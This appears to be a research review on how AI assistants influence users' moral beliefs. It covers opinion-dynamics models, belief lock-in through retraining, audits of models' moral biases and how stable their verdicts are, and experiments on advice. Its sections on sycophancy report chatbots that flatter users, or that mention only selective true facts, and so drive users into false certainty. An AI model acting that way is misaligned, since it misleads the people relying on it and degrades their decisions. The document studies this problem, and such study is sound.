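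The analysis so far treats a and b as constants, but they may not be constant in real people. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses data on repeated belief updating with an AI and separates whether a person's reported belief moves at all from how far it moves. This matters because the same average can lead to different decisions. An average of a = 0.2 could mean that every seller at 20 moves to 32, and they all still sell to the stranger. It could also mean that one seller in five jumps to 80 while the rest stay at 20, so one uncle in five gets the laptop.

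The assistant's weight may vary too. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how false beliefs grow in conversations with chatbots. It estimates that the human influences the chatbot in strong but brief bursts, and that the chatbot's influence on the human becomes the larger of the two after about two turns. So an assistant that yields to the human in its next reply might still influence the conversation more than that reply suggests.

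### Many users and one immovable assistant

Now suppose the assistant stays at 80 for everyone, and each user moves a fifth of the way towards it in every round. Each user's distance from the assistant then shrinks by a fifth per round, and so does the distance between any two users. Sellers who start at 20 and 60 are 40 points apart. After one round they are 32 points apart, and after five rounds about 13, or 33% of the original gap. The gap would narrow at the same rate if the assistant stayed at 30 or any other number, but users would converge on that number instead.

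Talking to each other wouldn't keep the sellers from adopting the view of a party that never changes its own. This literature calls such a party a stubborn agent. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) explains that a single stubborn agent whose influence reaches everyone brings the whole group to consensus on that agent's view. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, prove this under weaker assumptions than earlier work.

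A second stubborn agent prevents consensus. In an example from *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, someone placed between two stubborn agents settles exactly halfway between their views. A seller who listened equally to an assistant fixed at 80 and a grandmother fixed at 10 would settle at 45. Adding advisers can therefore break one party's dominance without giving the user any more say, because the seller's own starting view still has no effect.

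The user's view disappears because the model gives people no lasting attachment to their starting view. In 1990, Friedkin and Johnsen added this attachment by having each person keep giving some weight to the view they started with. If the seller gives 20% of the weight in each round to their original view of 20, and the rest to the usual average with an assistant fixed at 80, they settle at about 47 instead of 80. Across a population of such users, the spread of views never falls below about 56% of its original size. A fairly modest attachment to one's first view is therefore enough to stop everyone's views from collapsing to the assistant's, though the model doesn't distinguish integrity from stubbornness.

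An assistant can also shift opinion without advising anyone. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's model in which people write with an AI's help and readers see the opinion in the AI's text, which may differ from the writer's. A seller who asks for a kinder version of "I've had a better offer" might send the uncle a message that makes the seller sound half-willing to keep the promise, and the uncle would then respond to a view the seller doesn't hold.

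### When the assistant learns from its users

Assistants change when developers retrain them, and some of the text and ratings developers use reflect the assistant's earlier influence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop can entrench the beliefs people already hold, until alternatives become marginal or vanish.

The model has one assistant and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Every user keeps taking noisy measurements of it, and users don't talk to one another. The assistant gathers the users' overall beliefs, combines them and broadcasts the result. Each user then combines the broadcast with their own measurements.

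Users count the same evidence twice. Suppose many sellers tell an assistant that family promises allow exceptions. The next version learns this view from them and repeats it, and each seller mistakes the repetition for independent support. The sellers then write more confidently, and the version after that learns from this more confident writing.

In the model, λ₁ is how much the assistant trusts each user's belief, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the assistant's. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as precise. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, where N counts the users and the assistant. Above 1, the probability that everyone converges on the truth is zero, even though the users keep taking new measurements. With 100 users, the product passes 1 whenever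 both kinds of trust exceed 0.1.

The paper points out that people tend to give each person's view less weight as the group grows, so an assistant with millions of users may not pass this threshold as easily as that number suggests. If the assistant's total trust in its users stayed at 1 regardless of their number, lock-in would require each user to trust the assistant more than they trust themselves. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about a combination of learning and trust, and it doesn't show that any actual assistant has passed the threshold.

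Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted, which secretly took its views from the group. The four topics came from contested posts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, the group converged near one extreme or the other.

The lock-in simulation used language models in place of people, which weakens its result. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the final beliefs of such models hardly depend on their starting positions, contrary to DeGroot's prediction. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents built on DeepSeek V3 follow the averaging model closely, while those built on Mistral Large tend to diverge from it. The convergence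 in the lock-in simulation may therefore be partly due to the behavior of the language model that simulated the people.

The paper's evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a site offering access to ChatGPT. The researchers extracted concepts from the conversations, picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured how widely the users' concepts were spread across a tree of related ideas. They expected this diversity to fall over time, and to turn downwards whenever a new version of the model replaced the old one.

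Diversity in these value-laden concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, however, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes. The team also followed the most active 1% of users individually. For these users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, though only two of the effects were statistically significant.

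Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed at about the same time. The measure also tracks which ideas come up in people's messages, not what people conclude. If a thousand users all asked about promises to relatives, their messages would look very uniform even if each user reached a different answer.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach a less pessimistic conclusion from a related model. Their users average one another's views as well as the assistant's, and they test whether the assistant brings the users' final consensus closer to what they would believe if they pooled all their private information perfectly. A group whose members mostly talk to one another already has too much influence, and an assistant that retrains quickly on current opinion reinforces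 that imbalance. When retraining is fast enough, no range of training-data weightings reliably helps across different kinds of society, but some do when it is slow enough.

Several local assistants do better still in this model, improving learning in every environment the paper considers if each learns from people who know about a particular topic. In the case of the mother who might move into a care home, such an assistant might learn mainly from carers and from people who have moved. So a loop between users and an assistant can also help people pool what they know, depending on how fast the assistant is retrained and whose views it learns from.

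Having several assistants might also divide people. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained two copies of each of three language models on simulated feedback. One copy received 90% of its feedback from Democrats, and the other received 90% from Republicans. On unseen survey questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier experiment found that political identity predicts which assistant people choose, even when they earn money for accurate answers. In a simulation that combined the two effects, with 5,000 users and four assistants, small initial differences between the assistants could grow as each learned from its own audience.

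The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme, and real developers may balance or pool their feedback. In a smaller test, pooling cut the rate of different answers from about 32% to 4%. Feedback from separate audiences may make assistants diverge. Pooled feedback gives everyone a common target, but as Törnberg and colleagues point out, somebody then has to decide whose preferences define it.

### When agreement carries no information

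In the averaging model, two parties who already agree don't change their views. But people tend to become more confident when someone agrees with them, and often they should. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the right size for that increase in confidence.

Suppose the seller is 60% sure that selling to the stranger is all right, which makes the odds 60 to 40, or 1.5. The assistant agrees. How much its agreement should count depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the assistant would agree if the seller were right divided by the chance that it would agree if the seller were wrong. If the assistant endorses 80% of correct views and 40% of mistaken ones, the ratio is 2. That doubles the odds to 3, so the seller should be 75% sure. If the seller asks twice more and counts each answer as fresh evidence, the odds rise to 6 and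 then 12, and the seller becomes about 92% sure.

But an assistant that always agrees would have agreed either way, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the seller should still be at 60% however many rounds they go through. Even a good adviser's later answers add little, since an adviser who has just approved the sale will probably approve it again.

Most assistants presumably fall somewhere in between. An assistant might, for example, flatter the user half the time and otherwise judge as well as that adviser. It would then endorse 90% of correct views and 70% of mistaken ones, so its approval should raise the seller's confidence only from 60% to about 66%. An objection should have a much larger effect, lowering that confidence from 60% to 33%, because flattery never produces objections and they are still three times as likely when the seller is wrong. A user who suspects flattery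 therefore has good reason to discount the assistant's praise but not its criticism.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to test whether knowing about the problem is enough to protect a user who reasons perfectly. The simulated user starts at 50% on a factual question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and voices an opinion in each round. The chatbot has two pieces of relevant data. With some probability it gives the response that best supports what the user has just said, true or not, and otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

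This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It became significantly more common when just 10% of responses were sycophantic, and it happened half the time when all of them were. In the fully sycophantic case, the first opinion the user voiced determined which way they went, and because they started at 50%, that opinion was equally likely to fall on either side. The user technically dominates here, but the outcome follows from a passing remark and hardly reflects their values.

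Two remedies helped without solving the problem. One restricted the chatbot to true data, so that it could only choose which truths to mention, but some users still spiralled into certainty. The other gave users full knowledge of how the chatbot worked, except for its degree of sycophancy, which they had to infer. This greatly reduced the rate of spiralling, but moderate sycophancy still did harm. Very heavy sycophancy did less harm because users could spot it. Informed users found selective truths harder to detect than inventions, which is a problem for the son who asked about his mother's falls and got an accurate but one-sided list of facts.

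Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result. In their model, the assistant generates examples that fit the user's current hypothesis, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. Averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis doesn't change, so the group learns nothing, but each user becomes steadily surer of whichever hypothesis they happened to voice. When 557 people tried to discover a rule about numbers in an experiment by Batista and Griffiths, an ordinary chatbot left them less likely to find it, and more confident, than random examples did. The task was abstract and low-stakes, with a correct answer that everyone accepts.

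An assistant can change its answer without flattering anybody. If the seller mentions that the uncle has already found a cheaper laptop, an honest assistant should move towards the sale too. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a way to separate flattery from justified changes, by measuring how much further a model shifts towards the user's view than a rational reasoner would, given the information the user supplied. Its measures don't need a known correct answer, which makes them attractive for moral questions.

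### What the equations leave out

Averaging never takes anyone outside the range of the starting views, but exchanging reasons can. Suppose the seller starts at 20 and the assistant at 30, so both favour the stranger. The seller mentions that the uncle has given away his old computer, and the assistant points out that a promise is more binding once somebody has acted on it. Neither had connected these points before, and both might now reasonably move to 90, in favour of the uncle. The averaging model would put them between 20 and 30. It describes people who respond to one another's positions, which is close to moral deference, so it probably fits best where people do the least reasoning together.

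The models also leave out moral understanding. In them, a seller who reaches 68 by trusting the assistant is no different from one who gets there by seeing why the promise matters. The Bayesian models do include evidence, but the user in them already knows how strongly each item bears on the question, which is often what people in a moral disagreement are arguing about.

The averaging formula also has no term for who is right. The move from 20 to 68 is an improvement if the seller ought to keep the promise and a mistake if the sale is fine. A large a may mean that someone is gullible, or that they know their adviser has better judgement and sensibly defer. Some models do include the truth. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) describes one in which some people's opinions move directly towards the truth, whatever the others think.

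Adding such a pull to the laptop example would change the result, but the seller could still make the wrong decision. Suppose the assistant is fixed at 80, and in each round the seller moves a fifth of the way towards it and a tenth of the way towards the right answer. If the right answer is 100, the seller settles at about 87, closer to the truth than the assistant is. If it is 0, the seller settles at about 53 and still narrowly makes the wrong decision. The tenth is an invented figure for the strength of whatever moves a person towards the right answer, such as hearing the disappointment in the uncle's voice or noticing that an argument doesn't work. Nobody has measured that strength.

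## Audits of models: which moral views they bring and how steadily they hold them

The averaging model describes the assistant with two numbers, its starting view and how far it moves towards a user who disagrees. Researchers can estimate both without recruiting users by auditing the assistant. They give it moral dilemmas, vary the wording while keeping the facts the same, and compare its answers with people's. They estimate its starting view from its answer to a neutral wording, and its movement from how much that answer changes when they add a user's opinion.

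*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies, with the original wording, options and rating scale. When a model replied that it had no moral preferences, the study asked it to pick an option anyway. Requiring a choice keeps the comparison with people fair, but it also produces answers that an ordinary user might never have received.

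A model's answers can also depend on how a question is formatted. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not stand. That casts doubt on results like those of *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), which put driverless-car dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 and suggested that models share people's preferences but hold them more uncompromisingly. A careful auditor therefore asks each question in several ways, and asks each version more than once because a model can give different answers to identical text.

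The method can limit which models researchers can test. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) checks whether models rank values transitively, meaning that a model that ranks honesty above loyalty, and loyalty above money, also ranks honesty above money. The test requires the probabilities a model assigns to its next word, so it covers GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 but not Claude, and it runs every model with reasoning mode off. The same models may give users different answers with reasoning on.

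### Which way the models lean

The best-known audit of which moral views models bring is *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes its four experiments. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models gave more altruistic answers than the people did to the group problems. In the moral dilemmas, they had a stronger preference than the people did for doing nothing (omission bias), even where acting would have helped more people.

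The models also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was phrased. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias says no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. The laptop seller could likewise get a "no" to both "Should I keep my promise to my uncle?" and "Should I take the $300?" The phrasing would then have settled the matter rather than either party's values, although a seller who wants the money may well phrase the question to invite the answer they prefer.

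Cheung and colleagues found both biases again when they reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions in a study with 474 new participants, and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit. People's answers stayed relatively stable. For the son deciding about his mother's care home, the two biases would favor the same answer if he asked "Should I press her to move?" and opposite answers if he asked "Should I leave her where she is?"

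Omission bias may not always be a fault. An assistant that has heard only one side of a story has some reason to advise against drastic steps, because acting later is often easier than undoing an action. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that biases can be useful, and that choosing which ones a model should keep is itself an ethical decision. This defence doesn't justify a model answering no both when asked whether someone should act and when asked whether they should refrain.

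The final experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version that developers had tuned to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version with only its initial training did not, and neither did one that researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that developers had induced the biases by trying to make the model behave the way the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. If so, some of an assistant's moral leanings are unintended side effects of that tuning.

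Newer models may show less yes-no bias in moral judgments, at least when they reason first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) splits this bias into separate components. For Claude Opus 5, the estimates reach 0.32 in size with reasoning off, but all lie within about 0.02 of zero at the maximum reasoning setting. For GPT-5.5, the largest estimate falls from about 0.10 without reasoning to 0.03 at the high setting.

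Other researchers have asked whether better reasoning makes a model more utilitarian, judging acts more by their total effect on well-being, or less deontological, judging them less by duties and rules. They test this with two thought experiments. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path.

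In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put two trolley problems to GPT-4o and o1-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it replies. They asked each model each question 1,000 times, requesting a yes or no and the number of deaths. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never answered yes to pushing the man off the footbridge. The rates for o1-mini were 99.2% and 40.1%, although it refused to answer the footbridge question a third of the time. Pfeffer and colleagues interpreted this as a "utilitarian turn", but stressed that they had used only one wording and that any such audit describes one version of a model at one time.

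*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats the test on four OpenAI models with systematic changes to the prompt, and shows that testing one wording is not enough. GPT-4o had given few utilitarian answers to the trolley problem because the phrase "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals. When the question became "Is it morally permissible...?", all four models converged on the utilitarian answer, whether or not they were reasoning models. On the footbridge problem, the reasoning models tended to give more utilitarian answers, but they often refused or answered the other way.

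The two wordings also aren't equivalent. Many people who believe in a duty not to kill still think diverting the trolley is permissible, so a yes to the second question is weak evidence of utilitarianism. The footbridge case separates the two theories better, and the evidence for a shift there is real but patchy.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares models with people on allocation decisions and finds that models can look aligned in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones. An audit of mostly easy cases would therefore make an assistant look safer to defer to than it is, because the choice of adviser matters most on contested questions. Models may also misjudge what other people care about. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones. That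 could matter to someone who asks a model how much another person would mind a decision.

### Whether models notice what matters

An assistant's moral leaning would do less harm if the assistant reliably pointed out everything relevant, since the user could then weigh the considerations differently. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested this ability as one of five parts of moral competence. The other four were weighing the relevant features, giving reasons why they matter, combining the reasons into a judgement, and recognising what further information would help.

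The team tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first experiment, the models and members of the public answered questions about 12 published vignettes, and 590 raters compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five parts, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

Published vignettes may have been in the models' training data, and an author has already decided which details belong in the story. So Kilov and colleagues made 12 new scenarios from unpublished narratives, removed morally loaded language, and left the relevant details among irrelevant ones. On these scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant details. By the study's estimates, raters would prefer Claude's answer to the human one about 41%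 of the time, compared with about 53% on the published vignettes. GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3 and a group of professional philosophers did about as well as the public.

The models that missed relevant features were not significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching clear conclusions, so a fluent answer can hide a missed consideration. Suppose the son writes six paragraphs about his mother's falls, the cost of carers and his drive to work, and mentions halfway through that she plays cards with the neighbours every afternoon. An assistant that overlooks the card games can still produce a well-organised case for the care home, in which every reason supports the conclusion. The raters could compare two answers and might notice what one had left out, but a user normally sees only one.

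The human benchmark was demanding because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each vignette. Differences in style may also have swayed the raters, and GPT-4o helped rewrite the new scenarios it was then tested on. All six models are now old. More recent ones score well on some moral tasks. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), GPT-5's answers average 89 out of 100 on criteria from three ethical traditions, compared with 83 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 74 for humans'. These scores don't show whether either model would notice the card games.

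### How steady the verdicts are

People can check an adviser by retelling their own dilemma as a stranger's problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often this changes a model's verdict. They used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

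Trivial edits, such as a change to the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts across the four models, which is about how often verdicts changed when the text stayed the same. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3%. Pooling these retellings with a version that kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon gave rates from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed about 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one side. So if the answer changes when the seller retells the laptop story, the case may be a close one.

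The format of the task had a larger effect than how the story was told. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where operators' instructions go, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on a sample of 100 unedited stories. Even with longer reasoning, four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking) changed 19.4% of their verdicts between formats.

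The researchers also sent the stories with no instructions, which is closest to what ordinary users do. Across the four original models, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Most of these replies offered support and practical advice instead. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, and human annotators agreed only moderately when they did the same. But the drop suggests that many audits make models look more judgmental than they are in ordinary use.

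### When the user states a view

One of the Reddit posters had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of a cup of caffeinated tea. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models switched to blaming him, whereas an assistant that merely flattered users would have agreed with him. Across all the stories, adding such a line raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

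*The Moral Cost of Agreement* (Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2026) studied stated views more systematically in three versions of GPT-5.4 (the full model, Mini and Nano). The models rated short stories from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable). In one, a financial analyst uses unapproved software because he thinks it reduces errors. There were five stories for each of five moral domains, such as fairness and loyalty. An AI model generated them, and the researchers screened them and revised a few. They ran every prompt 33 times. They then added a user's opinion with a rating of −5, −2, +2 or +5. The −5 and +5 opinions also claimed a clear consensus.

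The measure of bending is how much closer the model's rating comes to the user's:

bending = |B − T| − |I − T|

Here B is the model's average rating when the user gives no opinion, I is its average rating when the user gives one, and T is the user's rating. In stories about authority, GPT-5.4 Mini had a B of 0.32. Its average rating moved 3.77 points closer to the user's, to −3.45, when the user said −5, but rose only to 0.39 when the user said +5.

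The table gives the number of domains, out of five, in which each model moved significantly towards the user.

| Model | User says −5 | User says −2 | User says +2 | User says +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Users who condemned an act therefore moved the model toward their view more easily than users who strongly approved of it. The limits of the scale can't explain this, because most of the starting ratings were below zero and had more room to rise than to fall. Strong approval sometimes moved the model's rating less than mild approval did. In stories about care and harm, Mini's rating rose from −1.72 to 0.52 when the user gave a rating of +2, but only to −1.25 when the user gave +5. Zhou and colleagues raise the possibility that training makes cautious answers easier to elicit than permissive ones.

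Each cell in the table is based on only five stories per domain. The prompts also mixed an opinion, a number and sometimes a claim of consensus, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A reported consensus is arguably weak evidence about what is acceptable, so some movement in response to it might be reasonable.

If the pattern holds, the assistant would agree more readily with an uncle who complains that the seller broke a promise than with a seller who insists that the sale was fine. This form of sycophancy is less familiar than flattery, and it harms someone who is absent from the conversation. But the models in this audit could reply only with a number, and they may be much more favorable to the user in free conversation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which models affirmed both sides of the same conflict in nearly half of cases.

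### When another model disagrees

Audits can also test how a model responds to an opponent that gives reasons. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models debate 1,000 of the most contested posts from the same forum. In one format, both models gave a verdict at the same time, read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. The models were told to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to agree.

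| Debate | Disagreed at first | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 | 46.4% | Gemini 41.2%, GPT-4.1 0.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

The percentages are shares of all 1,000 dilemmas, including those on which the models agreed at once. When Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed at first, Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 9% of the time. This difference mattered because GPT-4.1 began that debate by clearing the narrator and blaming the other party more often than Claude did, in 78.8% of cases compared with 55.6%.

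GPT-4.1 was far easier to sway when the models answered in turn, although it looks almost immovable here. When Claude went first, it and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each verdict already given in a round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing the same verdict by 9.2, Gemini's by 5.2, and Claude's by about 1.

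So b, the assistant's willingness to move in the averaging model, may not be fixed. It can depend on whether the assistant has already given a verdict when it hears the other view. Users usually speak first, so an assistant that firmly defends its earlier verdicts could still adopt the view in a user's opening message. Order also matters for a panel of AI advisers, whose members would need to answer before reading one another's answers for their agreement to mean much. Both points are extrapolations, since the opponents in the debates were other models. The researchers also ran each debate only once, on models that newer releases have replaced.

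### Whether any of this moves a person

An audit tests a model without a user, so it cannot measure the user's willingness to move (a in the averaging model). Maier told Dolan that it is "still an open question" how far the biases his team found influence people's judgements in practice.

They might not, for several reasons. The son may have decided before he asked, or he may distrust advice to do nothing because he can picture his mother on the kitchen floor. If he asks the question both ways round and gets "no" twice, he may stop listening. He could also take the first "no" as permission to put off a hard conversation until his mother falls again. The assistant's answer is the same in each case, so finding out which is most common requires giving people the advice and recording what they decide.

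## Experiments with a single piece of moral advice

The simplest way to test whether advice changes people's moral judgements is to give some people an argument for an act and others an argument against it, then compare their judgements. People are assigned to the groups at random, so the two groups should hold the same views on average before they read the advice.

### Contradictory advice about the trolley

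Much of this work builds on an experiment from ChatGPT's first month. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and varying only the wording. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others, and the researchers kept three answers on each side.

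A week later, they recruited 1,851 US residents and gave each one the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem, together with one of the six answers. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor. People who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read an argument against it. This held for both dilemmas and both labels, and in the footbridge version the advice reversed the majority view. The label made little difference, although the human advisor appeared to have a larger effect in the footbridge version, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

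When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. Many of them may have been right, since some of the advice must have matched what they already thought, but they can't all have been. Randomly assigned groups should give much the same answers without advice, yet the answers participants said they would have given still differed according to the advice they had read. In three of the four comparisons, this gap was at least as large as the gap between their actual judgements. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

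The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 participants, or 41%. After giving their judgement, participants had to identify their advisor and what it had recommended, and the researchers kept only those who got both right. They had registered this rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to suit the results, but it means the results describe only people who remembered the advice and who gave it. For example, if the advice shifted approval by a hypothetical 40 percentage points among these people and had no effect on the rest, the shift across all participants would be about 17 points.

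The rule could also have biased the comparison, because it removed people after they had read the advice. Someone who read the case for pushing the man, rejected it, and later misremembered the advisor as having agreed with them would fail the check and be excluded, even though the advice hadn't persuaded them. Someone who followed the advice is less likely to make this mistake. If this happened often, the remaining sample would exaggerate the advice's influence. The exclusions probably don't explain the whole effect, since later experiments that dropped far fewer people also found an effect.

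Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT corrupts its users' moral judgement. The inconsistency of its advice supports that conclusion more than the advice's influence on users does. Advice that favours either side at random can only add noise, but users this easily swayed would also move towards better answers if the advice were usually right.

Their experiment had no group without advice, so it couldn't show which of the two arguments had changed people's answers. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added such a group. In Japan, 111 people answered without advice, and 1,814 others answered a single question after reading GPT-4's advice, which was attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. About half of the unadvised group approved of diverting the trolley, and advice shifted approval in both directions. In the footbridge dilemma,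 where 22.5% approved without advice, advice had no detectable effect.

In the earlier experiment, advice had produced its most striking result on the footbridge dilemma. Ikeda suggests that logical arguments may not shift a judgement that rests on strong negative feeling, and that culture may matter too. The exclusions in the earlier study could also have contributed to the difference. Ikeda's comparison is less controlled than it appears, because the unadvised group took part in a separate survey that included several other questionnaires.

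In another of Ikeda's tasks, people chose between two surgeons, a man with 20 years' experience and a woman with 30. Without advice, about 22% chose the man. Advice to choose him raised that share, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert. Advice to choose the woman changed little, because most people chose her without advice and there were fewer people left to persuade.

### Everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues used ordinary conflicts, such as the promised laptop, rather than trolley dilemmas, which few people will ever face. They designed their three studies to find out whether advice persuades people and why.

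In Study 1, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas, each followed by GPT-4o's case for the selfish or the altruistic option. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT-4o or Frederick Shields, who supposedly had a PhD in philosophy. Participants used a slider to indicate what should be done, scored from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic). Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The adviser's name made no significant difference.

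Among people who believed the adviser was ChatGPT, the direction of the advice had a significant effect on only three of the six dilemmas. Landes and colleagues based the later studies on two of these, the laptop and a used car. Because they picked cases where advice had already worked, those studies are better evidence of how advice persuades than of how often it does.

Study 2 tested whether people follow an adviser because it has given good advice before. The researchers had 490 people answer the laptop or car dilemma and then try out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to give either very useful advice or advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After three exchanges, participants saw their original dilemma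 again with one of the passages from Study 1, which they took to be AdviceAI's latest answer.

Participants had rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50. But the version's track record had no significant effect on how far the final passage moved them. The table gives the average shifts in slider points, calculated from the paper's statistical model, with positive numbers for moves towards the altruistic option.

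| AdviceAI's earlier answers | Shift after altruistic advice | Shift after selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6 | −18 |
| Useless | +11 | −18 |

The final passage also undid most of the damage to the useless version's rating, raising it from −33 to about 1. Participants seem to have judged AdviceAI largely by the last thing it told them.

Selfish advice had the larger effect in Study 2, although people in Study 1 had rated it far lower than altruistic advice (39 versus 79 out of 100). This may be partly because the slider left more room to move in the selfish direction. In Study 3, people's average starting point was 25 points from the altruistic end and 75 from the selfish end.

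Study 3 kept the adviser the same and varied the reasons it gave. After trying the useful version of AdviceAI, 663 people read a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group got the sensible reasons from the earlier studies. The second got no argument, only a restatement of the dilemma to make the passage about as long. The third got nonsensical reasons, namely that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the $300.

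The recommendation without reasons moved answers 7 points towards the selfish option. Adding sensible reasons didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Adding absurd reasons moved answers 7 points towards the altruistic option instead. The researchers hadn't predicted this effect and advise treating it with caution.

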